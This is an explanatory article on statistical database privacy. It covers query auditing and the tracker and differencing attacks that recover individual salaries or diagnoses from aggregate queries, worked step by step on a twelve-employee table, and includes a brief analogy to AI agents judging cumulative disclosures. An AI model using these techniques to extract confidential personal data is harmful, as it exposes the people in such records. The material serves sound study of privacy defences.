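# Query auditing, tracker attacks and the limits of judging each disclosure against history

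## What does it mean to judge a disclosure against what has already been revealed?

A statistical database holds confidential records but lets people query only aggregates, such as the number of records that fit a description, the sum of their values, or the largest value. Census offices, hospitals and advertising companies keep such databases. The purpose is to let outsiders learn about groups without learning about the individuals in them. But aggregates are computed from individual values, so a person who collects enough of them can sometimes work out a single record. Computer scientists began studying this problem around 1970. One of their remedies is query auditing, in which the system checks each new question together with the answers it has already given, and withholds the new answer if the combination would expose someone.

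Dobkin, Jones and Lipton stated in 1979 that the aim of protection is to ensure that no sequence of queries is enough to deduce exact information about any individual in the database. A system can fail to meet this aim even if no single answer exposes anyone on its own. Whether an answer is safe to give therefore depends on what the recipient already knows.

In *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989), Adam and Wortmann describe a hospital where physicians may read whole records but statistical researchers may retrieve only aggregates. They assume that passwords and access rights work as they should, and worry about an authorised researcher who misuses answers that the system was right, by its own rules, to give him. The problem can also arise without a computer. They repeat a 1971 account that the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a statistical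 list of 188 Illinois doctors in 1963. The list was split into more than two dozen categories and then again by specialty and area of residence, so finely that a reader could pick out individual doctors.

### The records and the questions

An example from *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) illustrates the definitions. It has twelve employees of a college of mathematical sciences at a hypothetical university, with salaries in thousands of dollars.

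| No. | Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 |
| 2 | Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 |
| 3 | Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| 4 | Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| 5 | Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 |
| 6 | Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| 7 | Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 |
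| 8 | Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 |
| 9 | Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 |
| 10 | Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 |
| 11 | Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| 12 | Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 |

The twelve salaries add up to $194K. The seven men earn $104K of that and the five women $90K. The original table also has a column for political contributions, which behaves the same way as the salary column. The questioner never sees the table. The names are only for the reader, and no query may use them.

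A query specifies a group of records and a statistic to compute over it. A logical formula describes the group by joining attribute values with AND, OR and NOT. The records that match the formula are called the query set. For "Male AND computer science", the query set is Adams, Grady and Lord. For "Male OR NOT computer science", it is everyone except Dodd and Irons. Those ten people earn $176K in total.

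Three statistics matter most in this literature. A count query returns the size of the query set, a sum query returns the total of some value over it, and a max query returns the largest value in it. Denning and colleagues write counts and sums as one family:

q(C) = Σ xᵢᵐ, added up over every record i that matches the formula C.

Here xᵢ is the value in record i that we are interested in, such as the salary. With m = 0, every matching record contributes 1, so the result is the count. With m = 1, the result is the sum, and dividing it by the count gives the mean. With m = 2, the result is the sum of squares, which is needed to compute the variance. For any m, the result is additive, meaning that if two groups have no members in common, the result for both together is the sum of their separate results. For example, $104K for the men and $90K for the women add up to $194K for the college.

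Max queries work differently from sums. *Data Security* (Denning and Denning, 1979) groups them with medians as queries that select a value. The highest salary is $20K among the men and $25K among the women, so the highest in the whole college is the larger of the two, $25K. A maximum also constrains every member of its query set. The answer "$22K" for the statistics department means that none of its three members earns more than $22K and at least one earns exactly that. A total of $60K for the same department fixes what the three earn together but leaves many possibilities for their individual salaries, so a method that protects sums may be no use for maxima.

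The classical work assumes, for simplicity, that nobody adds, deletes or changes a record while users are querying the database. Real databases often do change, and Adam and Wortmann warn that this makes protection considerably harder, because a snooper can exploit differences between versions in ways that are difficult to foresee.

### What counts as a compromise

Denning and colleagues say that a compromise occurs when a questioner uses the answers to one or more queries to deduce confidential information he did not already know. They call the compromise positive if he learns the value itself, such as that Baker earns $15K, and negative if he learns only that some value is wrong, such as that Baker does not earn $25K.

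Adam and Wortmann sort compromises by how much the questioner learns. An exact compromise determines the protected value, while a partial compromise only narrows it down. A negative compromise is one form of partial compromise, and a good estimate is another. They count an estimate of a numerical value as a partial compromise when its variance falls below a threshold that the database administrator has chosen. Suppose the administrator decides that nobody should be able to estimate a salary with a standard deviation of less than $2K. With salaries measured in thousands of dollars, the variance threshold is then 4, and a questioner who can estimate Baker's salary with a lower variance has partially compromised the database.

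How much a negative compromise matters depends on how many possibilities it leaves. Salaries can be any whole number of thousands, so a questioner who rules out $25K for Baker learns very little. If a field has only two possible values, ruling out one reveals the other, so the negative compromise is equivalent to an exact one.

Which statistics count as sensitive is a matter of policy, not mathematics. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), use the simplest criterion: a statistic is sensitive if its query set has one member, because a sum over one person is that person's value. They also report a criterion that the US Census Bureau applied to economic data, under which a statistic is sensitive if a few respondents account for more than a certain percentage of the total. The employee table shows why a criterion like this is needed. The two women in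 computer science earn $18K together, and Dodd earns $15K of that, or 83 percent, so the total is a fair estimate of her salary.

Because the definition includes the phrase "previously unaware", whether an answer causes a compromise depends on what its recipient already knows. Suppose the salaries of the two professors of statistics, Engel and Flynn, total $40K. A stranger cannot deduce either salary from that total, so the answer is harmless. Engel knows that he earns $18K, so he can deduce that Flynn earns $22K, which is an exact compromise. Denning and Schlorer note that a system may for this reason treat groups of two as sensitive as well.

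Some of what a questioner knows comes from outside the system, such as from a staff directory, an acquaintance or his own payslip, and the system has no record of it. Adam and Wortmann regard assumptions about this outside knowledge as crucial, and hold that a protection method works better the more of it the method takes into account. The rest of what he knows comes from the system's own answers, and the system can keep an exact list of these. In practice, judging a disclosure against what has already been revealed means judging it against that list. The list doesn't include Engel's payslip, or the answers a colleague obtained under another user name unless the system pools the logs of different users.

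### Three ways to decide whether to answer

One way is to apply a fixed rule to the question alone. Denning and Schlorer call such rules memoryless, since the system can apply them without a record of earlier queries. The best-known example limits the size of the query set. In a database of n records, the system answers only if the query set has between k and n − k members. The upper limit is needed because a query about nearly everybody can identify the few people it omits. With k = 2, the college database would answer questions about groups of two to ten people and refuse the rest.

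Another memoryless rule depends on the attributes that a question names. The system multiplies the numbers of values these attributes can take to get the number of cells in the table, and refuses if the average number of records per cell is below some minimum. In the college, sex and department give 2 × 3 = 6 cells for twelve people, or two per cell. Adding position gives 18 cells and an average of two thirds of a person per cell. A system that required an average of two would therefore answer questions about sex and department but refuse any that also included position. Such rules take little computation and are predictable, and a given question gets the same verdict every time. But because they ignore earlier questions, they are vulnerable to trackers, which are permitted groups that a questioner uses as padding to get information about forbidden ones.

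The system can instead keep a log of its past answers and check whether a new answer, combined with the old ones, would expose somebody. Denning and Schlorer call this audit-based control. To their knowledge, the statistician Ivan Fellegi was the first to suggest it, though he offered no practical way to do it. Under this kind of rule, the system may answer a person's question on Monday and refuse the same question on Friday, even though the records have not changed, because of what he asked in between.

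Another approach is to answer most questions but blur every answer given, by adding a random error, rounding, or computing the statistic from a random sample of the query set. Rounded to the nearest $5K, for example, a true total of $51K for computer science would be reported as $50K. The system refuses fewer questions, but honest researchers also get slightly inaccurate figures. There is a definite answer to how large the errors must be before they protect anyone, but deriving it takes some mathematics.

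Real systems mix these approaches. Advertisers use Google's Ads Data Hub to query data about the people who saw or clicked on their advertisements. Google's *Privacy checks* describes a fixed rule on size, under which most queries return a row of results only if it covers at least 50 users. The service also has a rule that depends on history. According to Google's *Difference checks*, the system compares new results with the same customer's earlier ones. If a campaign showed 400 users in one job and shows 401 in the next, the system withholds the new row because it differs from the earlier one by a single user. The system compares the individual users behind the totals, so two groups of equal size with no members in common can both pass.

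In one version of the service, advertisers who find these checks awkward can choose random noise instead. Google's *Noise injection* puts the minimum for data on advertisement views in that mode at roughly 20 users, well below 50. The service still limits how often a customer may run the same query on the same data with noise switched on, so noise has reduced the need to keep track of past answers there but hasn't removed it.

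### What the questioner knows about the rule

The standard assumption is that the questioner knows the rule the system applies, including its thresholds. Cryptographers assume the same about their systems. Denning and Denning write that an intruder may know the algorithms for enciphering and deciphering a message, so security has to rest on the secrecy of the key and the difficulty of deciphering messages without it. In a statistical database, the records have to stay secret, as do the particular random errors if the system adds any, but the rule is not treated as secret.

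In practice, some systems keep their thresholds secret and others don't. Denning and Schlorer mention that the parameters of the Census Bureau's criterion usually stayed secret; Google publishes its thresholds. A secret threshold is weak protection, because anyone who knows from a staff directory how many people work in each department can ask about groups of different sizes and note where the refusals begin. It is safer to design for a questioner who already knows the threshold. Such a questioner can also reason about why the system refused a query, so the refusal itself may reveal information.

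### The same decision for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps by sending messages and calling tools, such as a mail program or a search engine. When it handles confidential material and deals with outsiders, it must decide what to disclose in each message, which is similar to deciding whether a database should answer a query. An agent that recruits for a company may know the salary limit for a post, the names of the other candidates and why the last holder left, and each reply to an applicant reveals something that it cannot take back. The agent can apply a per-step check, which tests the next message alone, or a cumulative check, which tests that message together with all recorded disclosures. The first resembles a fixed rule on the question and the second resembles auditing. The analogy is loose in places, because a sentence in an e-mail can imply things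 that its sender never listed, while a database answers from a short list of functions whose results can be written as equations. An agent's record of its own disclosures may also be incomplete, while a database can log every answer it gives. A theorem about sums over twelve salaries therefore does not automatically apply to an agent, and someone has to show, case by case, that its conditions hold or measure what the agent actually gives away.

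## Why does refusing to answer about small groups not protect anyone?

The simplest attack on a statistical database, called a differencing attack, uses two questions about groups that differ by one person. The questioner subtracts one answer from the other to get that person's value. Wu (2021), in *Reconstruction Attacks*, gives the example of a new employee who has just joined the employer's health insurance plan. The employer can get statistics from the insurer but no individual files. It asks how many employees who joined the company before the newcomer's start date have a certain stigmatised illness, then asks again with the cut-off one day later. If the answers are 417 and 418, and nobody else started on that day, the employer has learned that the newcomer has the illness.

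Wu uses the example to argue against the most natural defence, which is to replace every small answer with something like "less than 5". That defence stops a cruder question, in which the employer asks how many employees with the newcomer's birthday and postcode have the illness, and gets the answer 1. But it doesn't hide 417 or 418, because neither count is small.

### The group-size rule

If a database has no size limit, the questioner doesn't need to subtract. Suppose he knows that Dodd, in the college table, is a woman and a professor of computer science. He asks how many people fit that description and gets 1. He then adds the condition that the person earns $15K. If the count is still 1, he has her salary, and if it drops to 0, he can try another figure. In 1970 Hoffman and Miller published a procedure of this kind, which uses only counts of people who meet several conditions at once.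 Denning and Schlorer trace computer scientists' interest in the problem to that work.

The group-size rule stops this, because the system answers only about groups of between k and n − k members. Without the upper limit, the questioner could ask for the total salary of everyone in the college, which is $194K, and the total for everyone except female professors of computer science, which is $179K. These groups have twelve and eleven members, yet the difference of $15K is Dodd's salary. In general, for any description C,

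q(C) = q(everyone) − q(not C).

With k = 2, the college answers only about groups of two to ten people.

Under this rule the system refuses to reveal even the payroll of the whole college, because the college has twelve people and a query may cover at most ten. The refusal achieves little, since the system still gives the men's total and the women's total, and anyone can add them.

The rule blocks the two questions about eleven and twelve people. But the attack works with any two groups that differ only by Dodd, and many such pairs are in the middle of the size range.

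### The individual tracker

Schlörer (1975), in *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank*, described a systematic way to find such groups in a data bank that returns the number of records matching a logical condition. His technique could retrieve a complete personal record despite conventional restrictions on output, and the query language needed only AND and either NOT or OR. Denning and colleagues restate the technique to cover sums as well as counts.

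Suppose that the questioner has a description C that fits exactly one person. He splits it into two parts, A and B, so that

C = A AND B.

He then forms a new description, the individual tracker:

T = A AND NOT B.

Everyone who fits A either fits B as well, and so belongs to C, or does not fit B, and so belongs to T. Nobody belongs to both. Counts and sums over separate groups add up, so q(A) = q(C) + q(T), and therefore

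q(C) = q(A) − q(T).

The system will never answer q(C), because group C has one member. It will answer q(A) and q(T) if both groups are of permitted size. Since T lies inside A, this only requires that T has at least k members and A has at most n − k.

For Dodd, C is "female AND computer science AND professor". Let A be "female" and B be "computer science AND professor". Then T is every woman who is not a professor of computer science, namely Cook, Flynn, Irons and Knapp. The questioner first checks that C fits only one person by subtracting the four people in T from the five women. Then he asks for the total salary of each group. The women earn $90K and the people in T earn $75K, so Dodd earns $90K − $75K = $15K. Both groups are within the size limits of two and ten.

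Subtracting sums in this way is the result that Denning and colleagues credit to Palme (1974). Schlörer's own version used only counts, so the questioner had to guess at each fact and test the guess. To test whether Dodd has some characteristic a, he computes

count(C AND a) = count(T OR (A AND a)) − count(T).

The combined group on the right contains T and lies inside A, so its size is always permitted. If he guesses a salary of $25K, the combined group is T plus any woman who earns $25K. Cook and Knapp earn $25K but are already in T, and Dodd does not earn $25K, so the count stays at four and the difference is 0. If he guesses $15K, Dodd joins the group, the count rises to five, and the difference is 1. Guessing one figure at a time is slow, but he can also ask about ranges, such as salaries of $15K or less. By halving the range each time, he can find one value among 32 with five guesses.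 The method also works on facts that cannot be summed, such as a diagnosis.

The individual tracker is limited because the questioner must know enough to single out his target. If he knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science, his description also fits Irons. He can establish that one of the two earns $15K, but not which one. He has narrowed Dodd's salary to two possibilities without learning the exact figure.

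A questioner can get around a refusal to answer about small groups by adding other people to the question. Suppose he had started from A = "female AND computer science", which fits Dodd and Irons. His tracker would then be Irons alone, and the system would refuse to answer. Schlörer's solution was to add a mask, a group of people outside A, to both questions. Here the mask can be the men in statistics, Engel and Jones. Dodd, Irons, Engel and Jones earn $56K in total, and Irons, Engel and Jones earn $41K. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels out the mask and again gives Dodd's salary, $15K.

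Denning and Schlorer describe the whole family of attacks as padding the small group until it is large enough, then subtracting the padding. Splitting a description into parts is a convenient way to find the padding, but any group that excludes Dodd works if its size is permitted both without her and with her added.

### The general tracker

Schlörer's method requires a new tracker for each victim. Denning and colleagues showed that one tracker can work for the whole database. They call this a general tracker, meaning any description T whose group has between 2k and n − 2k members. In the college with k = 2, the group must have between four and eight members, so "Male" qualifies with seven.

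The questioner first finds the total for the entire database, which the system will not give him directly:

Q = q(T) + q(not T).

Then, for any description C that fits fewer than k people, he computes

q(C) = q(C OR T) + q(C OR not T) − Q.

The group "C OR T" contains everyone in T plus the members of C who are outside T, and the group "C OR not T" contains everyone outside T plus the members of C who are inside it. Adding the two counts therefore counts everyone in the database once and the members of C one extra time. Subtracting Q, the count for the whole database, leaves the count for C.

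The stricter limits on T also ensure that neither "C OR T" nor "C OR not T" is refused. "C OR T" is at least as large as T, so it has at least 2k members. It exceeds T by at most the size of C, which is less than k, so it has fewer than (n − 2k) + k = n − k members. The same holds for "C OR not T", because "not T" also has between 2k and n − 2k members.

For Dodd, with T as "male", the questions are these:

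| Group | Members | Total salary ($K) |
|---|---|---|
| T: men | 7 | 104 |
| not T: women | 5 | 90 |
| C OR T: men, plus any female professor of computer science | 8 | 119 |
| C OR not T: women, plus any female professor of computer science | 5 | 90 |

Adding the first two rows gives Q = $104K + $90K = $194K and a total of twelve people in the database. Adding the last two rows and subtracting these totals gives a count of 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, which confirms that the description fits one person, and a salary of $119K + $90K − $194K = $15K. Every group in the table has between five and eight members, so the system's own rule allows all of these questions.

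In this case the women's $90K cancels because Dodd is a woman and so lies outside T. The calculation reduces to $119K − $104K, a differencing attack with the men as padding. With the full formula, the questioner doesn't need to know whether his target is in T, and the formula also works when C has several members, some in T and some outside it.

Once he has Q, he needs only a few more queries to work out another person's salary. Grady is the only male administrator in computer science. Adding that description to the query for men leaves their total at $104K. Adding it to the query for women includes Grady and raises the total to $100K. So Grady earns $104K + $100K − $194K = $10K, which the questioner finds using the same tracker and two further sums. If he can't tell whether the system refused his original question because the group was too small or too large, he may have to try a second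 formula, but Denning and colleagues show that he never needs more than four queries beyond the two that gave him Q.

The second formula is for groups that are too large. It applies the same trick to the people left out and subtracts them:

q(C) = 2Q − q(not C OR T) − q(not C OR not T).

The query "male OR professor" matches everyone except Irons. That is eleven people, one over the limit, so the system refuses to give their total earnings. The men and Irons together earn $107K, and the women, including Irons, earn $90K. Everyone's total is $194K. Doubling it to $388K and subtracting $107K and $90K gives $191K, the total that the system refused to give.

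Denning and colleagues stress that a general tracker requires no prior knowledge about anyone in the database. This is true of building the tracker and computing the refused statistics, but to link the $15K to Dodd, the questioner still has to know that she is the female professor of computer science, which he could learn from a staff directory.

Publishing only percentages and averages does not stop the tracker, as Denning shows in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980). The men plus Dodd make up 8/12 of the college and the women 5/12. These fractions add up to 13/12, so the description C accounts for the extra 1/12. If the questioner multiplies a group's average salary by its share of the database, he gets its total divided by n, and these figures add and subtract just as totals do. For Dodd he gets 15/12 divided by 1/12, which is 15, without needing to know n.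 Rounding the published figures would introduce some error, which Denning considers a modest gain in security.

The cancellation depends on additivity, which maxima lack. The highest salary among the women is $25K with or without Dodd, so comparing the two maxima reveals only that she earns no more than $25K. Sometimes, though, two maxima reveal an exact salary. The highest salary in statistics is $22K, and among the men in statistics it is $20K. Flynn is the only woman there, so she must earn $22K. The group-size rule permits both queries, because the groups have three and two members.

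### Raising the minimum

The system could try to prevent a general tracker by raising k. A general tracker needs a group with between 2k and n − 2k members, which can exist only if k is at most n/4. In the college, k = 4 would rule out a general tracker, and the system would answer only about groups of four to eight people.

Denning and colleagues respond with the double tracker, a pair of descriptions T and U such that everyone in T is also in U. T must have between k and n − 2k members, and U between 2k and n − k. For a group C that is too small to ask about directly,

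q(C) = [q(C OR T) − q(T)] + [q(U) − q(U without the members of C who are in T)].

The first bracket gives the part of C outside T, and the second gives the part inside T. With k = 4, T can be the four mathematicians and U the eight professors, since every mathematician in the college is a professor. The mathematicians plus Dodd earn $98K and the mathematicians alone earn $83K, so the first bracket is $15K. Dodd is not a mathematician, so nobody is removed from U and the second bracket is zero. The groups again have between four and eight members.

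The double tracker works up to k = n/3. Denning and colleagues did not know whether more elaborate trackers could cover the remaining range up to n/2, and did not think the answer was worth the complexity. A questioner targeting one particular person often doesn't need a more elaborate tracker. Suppose the college sets k = 5, so it answers only questions about groups of five, six or seven people. "Statistics OR student" fits five people, who earn $66K in total. Adding Dodd to the group raises the total to $81K for six people, so Dodd earns $15K.

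The limit also blocks many honest queries. With k = 5, nobody can ask for the average salary in mathematics, which has four members, in statistics, which has three, or among professors, of whom there are eight. The same problem arises in larger databases. A hospital with 10,000 patient records would need a minimum above 2,500 to rule out general trackers and above 3,333 to rule out double trackers, and few diagnoses apply to that many patients. Denning and colleagues conclude that such limits would ruin the database as a source of statistics without securing its records.

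### How many databases have a tracker, and how hard is it to find?

Denning and colleagues prove a condition that guarantees a general tracker exists, so the attack is not limited to the example of twelve invented employees. Two records are distinguishable if some permitted description fits one and not the other, and indistinguishable records belong to the same class. If there are at least 2k + 1 classes and n is at least 4k, a general tracker exists, and it consists of some of the class descriptions joined by OR.

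In outline, the proof starts by merging classes, if necessary, until there are exactly 2k + 1, and picking 4k records with at least one from every class. The classes average fewer than two of these records each, so many must have only one. Because those classes add just one record at a time, a set of classes can always be chosen that holds exactly 2k of the 4k records. Let T be the description that joins the chosen classes. At least 2k records fit T and at least 2k do not, whichever classes the other records in the database belong to. T therefore has between 2k and n − 2k members, as a general tracker must.

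The condition is easy to meet. With k = 2, the college needs only five classes, and it has ten by sex, department and position. With k = 50, a database needs 200 records in 101 classes, and a single field with 101 different values, such as a postcode, would supply the classes. A similar result holds for double trackers when n is at least 3k. Denning and colleagues point out the irony that a database of more varied people is both more useful to researchers and more likely to have a tracker.

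The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If k = 2 and eight records fall into two classes of four, there are fewer than 2k + 1 = 5 classes, yet either class is a tracker. If the records fall into classes of one, one, one and five, no combination has exactly four members, so there is no general tracker. The database is still not safe, because the questioner can ask about all three people who are alone in their classes, then about two of them, and subtract. Those groups have three and two members, and the rule permits both.

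The evidence on how easily somebody can find an individual tracker comes from Schlörer's experiment on authentic medical data, in which ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. A questioner who knows ten characteristics of a patient can try every way of dividing them into A and B, which Denning and colleagues calculate takes at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. That many queries would be tedious by hand but easy for a program. Knowing ten facts about the patient is surely harder, though a relative, a colleague or an employer may well know that many.

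General trackers are even easier to find. Denning and colleagues report Schlörer's result that, if all the values in each category are equally likely, often more than 99 percent of the possible groups are trackers. The share is so high because a group formed by combining classes at random usually contains about half the database, which is the middle of the range that a tracker's size must fall in. The share is lower in the small college with k = 2, where sex, department and position can define 1,023 different groups and 802 of them (78 percent) are general trackers.

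These percentages need some care because real categories are not equally likely, and most of the possible groups have long descriptions with many ORs that nobody would type by chance. A person who tried only narrow descriptions, such as female administrators in mathematics, would seldom find a tracker, but he can also try broad ones. A broad attribute such as sex will usually split a population near the middle, and he can use the count the system returns to check whether the group is the right size. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had made a definitive study of the search in real databases, but they think finding a tracker is easy, and the construction gives good reason to agree.

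### What the database would have to give up

Denning and colleagues conclude that a database cannot give exact statistics for arbitrary groups and also keep its records completely secret. They discuss several ways to relax the first requirement.

Restricting the query language is the least promising defense. Suppose the college forbids OR and NOT, so that a question can only join attributes with AND. The questioner can still rebuild the missing groups by addition and subtraction. He asks for the total salaries of female professors ($87K, four people), women in mathematics ($50K, two people), everyone in statistics ($60K, three people) and men in statistics ($38K, two people). Subtracting the last total from the third gives $22K, the salary of Flynn, the only woman in statistics. The female professors are Dodd, Flynn and the two women in mathematics, so Dodd earns $87K − $50K − $22K = $15K.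 None of the four questions uses OR or NOT, and all four groups are of permitted size.

A system can also partition the database in advance into blocks of at least two people and answer only about whole blocks. Then no sequence of questions can isolate anything smaller than a block, because every sum or difference is made up of whole blocks. But this also rules out useful statistics. If Dodd, a professor, and Irons, a student, share a block, the college can no longer report a total for professors or for students, because either total would split the block. Denning adds that when people often enter and leave the database, the system must keep forming and re-forming the blocks, which can become burdensome.

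Alternatively, the system can give approximate answers. Denning argues that it should compute each answer from a random sample, because the attacks all depend on the questioner's control over which records enter each group. Denning and colleagues expect very large databases to be easier to secure than small or medium ones.

The system can still give exact answers if it limits which combinations of groups it will answer about. Each group used against Dodd is harmless by itself. A system that logs its answers could release the women's $90K and then withhold the $75K that would expose her.

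## Can a record of past questions stop the attack?

The total for the five women and the total for four of them together expose Dodd. A system can compare the group in each new query with the groups in its log, and refuse to answer if the new group shares too many people with an earlier one.

### A limit on overlap

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection such a rule gives. In their model every question asks for a sum over k people, no two questions may share more than r people, and the questioner already knows l of the values. To learn one more value, he needs at least

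1 + (k − (l + 1))/r

questions.

The proof counts the questions needed to isolate one value. The questioner must add and subtract his answers so that every other value he doesn't know cancels out. Suppose one of his questions covers k people. Leaving out the target and the l people whose values he knows, each of the remaining k − (l + 1) people must appear in at least one other question. Any other question contains at most r of them, so he needs at least (k − (l + 1))/r more questions. The argument still works if k is only the minimum group size.

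With k = 100, r = 1 and no values known in advance, the bound is 100 questions. A questioner who already knows 20 of the values needs at least 80. If the system stops answering after 99 questions, a questioner who knew none of the values in advance cannot work out anyone's exact value from the sums, however he chooses his questions.

Without that cap, the overlap rule may only delay him. Suppose the college sets k = 3 and r = 1. The questioner arranges six people in a grid and leaves Dodd outside it (salaries in thousands of dollars):

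| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Adams, 20 | Baker, 15 | Cook, 25 | 60 |
| Row 2 | Engel, 18 | Flynn, 22 | Grady, 10 | 50 |
| Column total with Dodd added | 53 | 52 | 50 | |

He asks for the two row totals, then for the three column totals with Dodd added to each. Every group has three members, and no two groups share more than one. The three column answers add up to $155K, which counts each of the six people once and Dodd three times. Subtracting the $110K for the two rows leaves $45K, so Dodd earns $15K.

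For any k, the same construction by Dobkin and colleagues takes 2k − 1 questions and k² − k + 1 people. When k = 100, it takes 199 questions and 9,901 people, so the minimum number of questions needed for a database of that size is between 100 and 199. They regard the obscurity of such attacks as hard evidence that it will be difficult to tell whether a series of simple questions can compromise a database.

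A small database may not contain enough people for any attack. With k = 100 and r = 1, the first group contains 100 people, the second adds at least 99 new ones, the third at least 98, and so on. An attack needs at least 100 groups, which together cover at least 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 people. A database of 1,000 records is therefore safe from exact compromise through sums, even if the system doesn't limit the number of questions.

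The same count shows how much this protection restricts the system. In a database of 1,000 records, ten permitted groups cover at least 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 people. An eleventh would need at least 90 people from outside the first ten, but at most 45 remain. The system can therefore answer questions about at most ten different groups, although the bound would allow 99 questions without risk.

Loosening the rule allows more questions but soon weakens the guarantee. With k = 100 and r = 50, the bound falls to three questions. Adam and Wortmann conclude that for typical values of k and r, the bound does not hinder a snooper in practice. Researchers often compare a group with part of it, such as all patients with those who received a certain treatment, but Adam and Wortmann point out that the rule prevents the system from releasing both sets of figures.

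### Auditing sums exactly

The overlap rule compares groups two at a time, but an attack may depend on combining many groups. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, proposed a method called Audit Expert that examines all the answered sums at once. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, describe its steps. The system writes each answered question as a row with one entry per person, 1 for a person in the group and 0 for anyone else. It then considers the span of these rows, which is every row a questioner could produce by multiplying them by numbers and adding the results. If the span contains a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the questioner can calculate that person's value.

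Suppose the college has released the men's and women's totals, and somebody now asks for the total for the men plus Dodd. The columns below use the numbering from the employee table, where Dodd is number 4.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men or Dodd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
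| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is a single-person row, so the auditor refuses the question. It refuses the $75K for the women other than Dodd for the same reason. It can still release the $51K for computer science, because combining that row with the totals for men and women doesn't isolate anyone. It can also release the payroll of the whole college, which the group-size rule withheld.

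The auditor keeps the rows in reduced form to avoid searching through endless combinations of them. It drops any row that follows from the others and rewrites the rest by elimination, as in solving simultaneous equations, until each row has a leading 1 in a column where all the other rows have 0. In that form, somebody is exposed exactly when a row has only one nonzero entry. For each new question, the auditor adds the new row, reduces again and looks for such a row. If it finds one, it refuses to answer and restores the earlier matrix.

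For sums over values that can be any real number, this test makes no mistakes. If Dodd's single-person row is in the span, combining the answers in the same way as the rows gives her salary. If it is not, the salaries, including hers, could be different without changing any answered total, so the questioner cannot work out hers. The test uses only the membership of the groups, never the salaries, which matters when a refusal could itself leak information.

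An example from Dobkin and colleagues shows how much more discriminating this is than the overlap rule. Nine contributors give money to political parties. The database releases only totals for contributors who share an industry, a political leaning, a level of favour from the administration or a region. The twelve totals each cover three people, and together they reveal what every contributor gave. No two groups share more than two people, so an overlap limit of two would permit all twelve totals and protect nobody. A limit of one would permit the first nine totals and refuse the three regional ones.

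Audit Expert would release the first nine totals and the one for the Northeast, then refuse the one for the West. By then a reader can work out that one of the three western contributors gave $120,000 more than the Democrat in the steel industry, one gave $30,000 more and one gave the same amount. The western total is therefore three times his gift plus $150,000. If the system released the true total, $330,000, everybody would be able to work out that he gave $60,000. The system also has to refuse the total for the South, because subtracting the southern and northeastern totals from the known overall total gives the western one.

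The guarantee covers only exact compromise, so the auditor in the college would still release the combined salary of the two women in computer science, $18K. Anyone who knows that the college pays nobody less than $3K could then work out that Dodd earns between $3K and $15K. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, by Lu, Li and colleagues, deals with policies that forbid narrowing a value to too small an interval. Earlier methods for enforcing such policies solved an optimisation problem over the whole log for every new question. Lu and colleagues instead store the current bounds on each value and update them after each answer, which saves time and space.

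The test also fails if a field has only a few possible values. If the field records whether a patient has an illness, a count of three cases in a group of three patients reveals that all of them have it, even though no single-person row appears. Auditing such fields is computationally much harder.

### How often the auditor has to refuse

A cautious auditor is of little use if it refuses most questions. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that sum auditing leads to few refusals when the database is large. The best argument for keeping a log is that researchers who query a large database get exact figures and are seldom refused.

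The algebra suggests why a larger database helps and where the benefit ends. Each answer that does not follow from earlier ones adds a dimension to the span. If the span reached n dimensions in a database of n records, it would contain every single-person row, so the auditor can give at most n − 1 independent answers. In the example of the nine contributors, the ten released totals amount to eight independent answers, so the auditor has reached the limit and can answer only questions whose answers a reader could already calculate. An auditor can reach the limit of eleven for a college of twelve in an afternoon, but can give up to 9,999 independent answers for a hospital with 10,000 patients.

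A badly chosen sequence of questions can cause refusals much earlier. Suppose the first question to reach the college's auditor is about the men and Dodd, a figure that nobody needs. The auditor answers it and must then refuse the total for the men, which many people would want. The system could try to choose in advance which questions to answer, to release as much harmless information as possible. Adam and Wortmann report that Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved this choice to be NP-complete, which means that no known method finds the best selection efficiently in every case.

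The ordinary check takes much less computation. Adam and Wortmann estimated that each new question takes at most on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of records, and in 1989 they considered the method suited to small databases. A modern computer can do the roughly 100 million steps needed for 10,000 records in a fraction of a second, but 100 million records would require around 10¹⁶ steps per question, so size remains an obstacle. If questions cover only ranges, such as patients aged 30 to 40, and fewer than n have been asked, the time grows only in proportion to n. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* proposes a static mode that needs much less time and storage, making it suitable for large databases as well.

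### Several users, one questioner

All these guarantees hold only if the log contains everything the questioner has learned. If the system keeps a separate log for each user, one person can ask for the men's total and a friend can ask for the total for the men plus Dodd. Subtracting one from the other gives Dodd's value, but neither log contains both questions. One person with two accounts can do the same. Adam and Wortmann doubt that auditing applies to real situations, partly because they think it infeasible to account for collusion among users.

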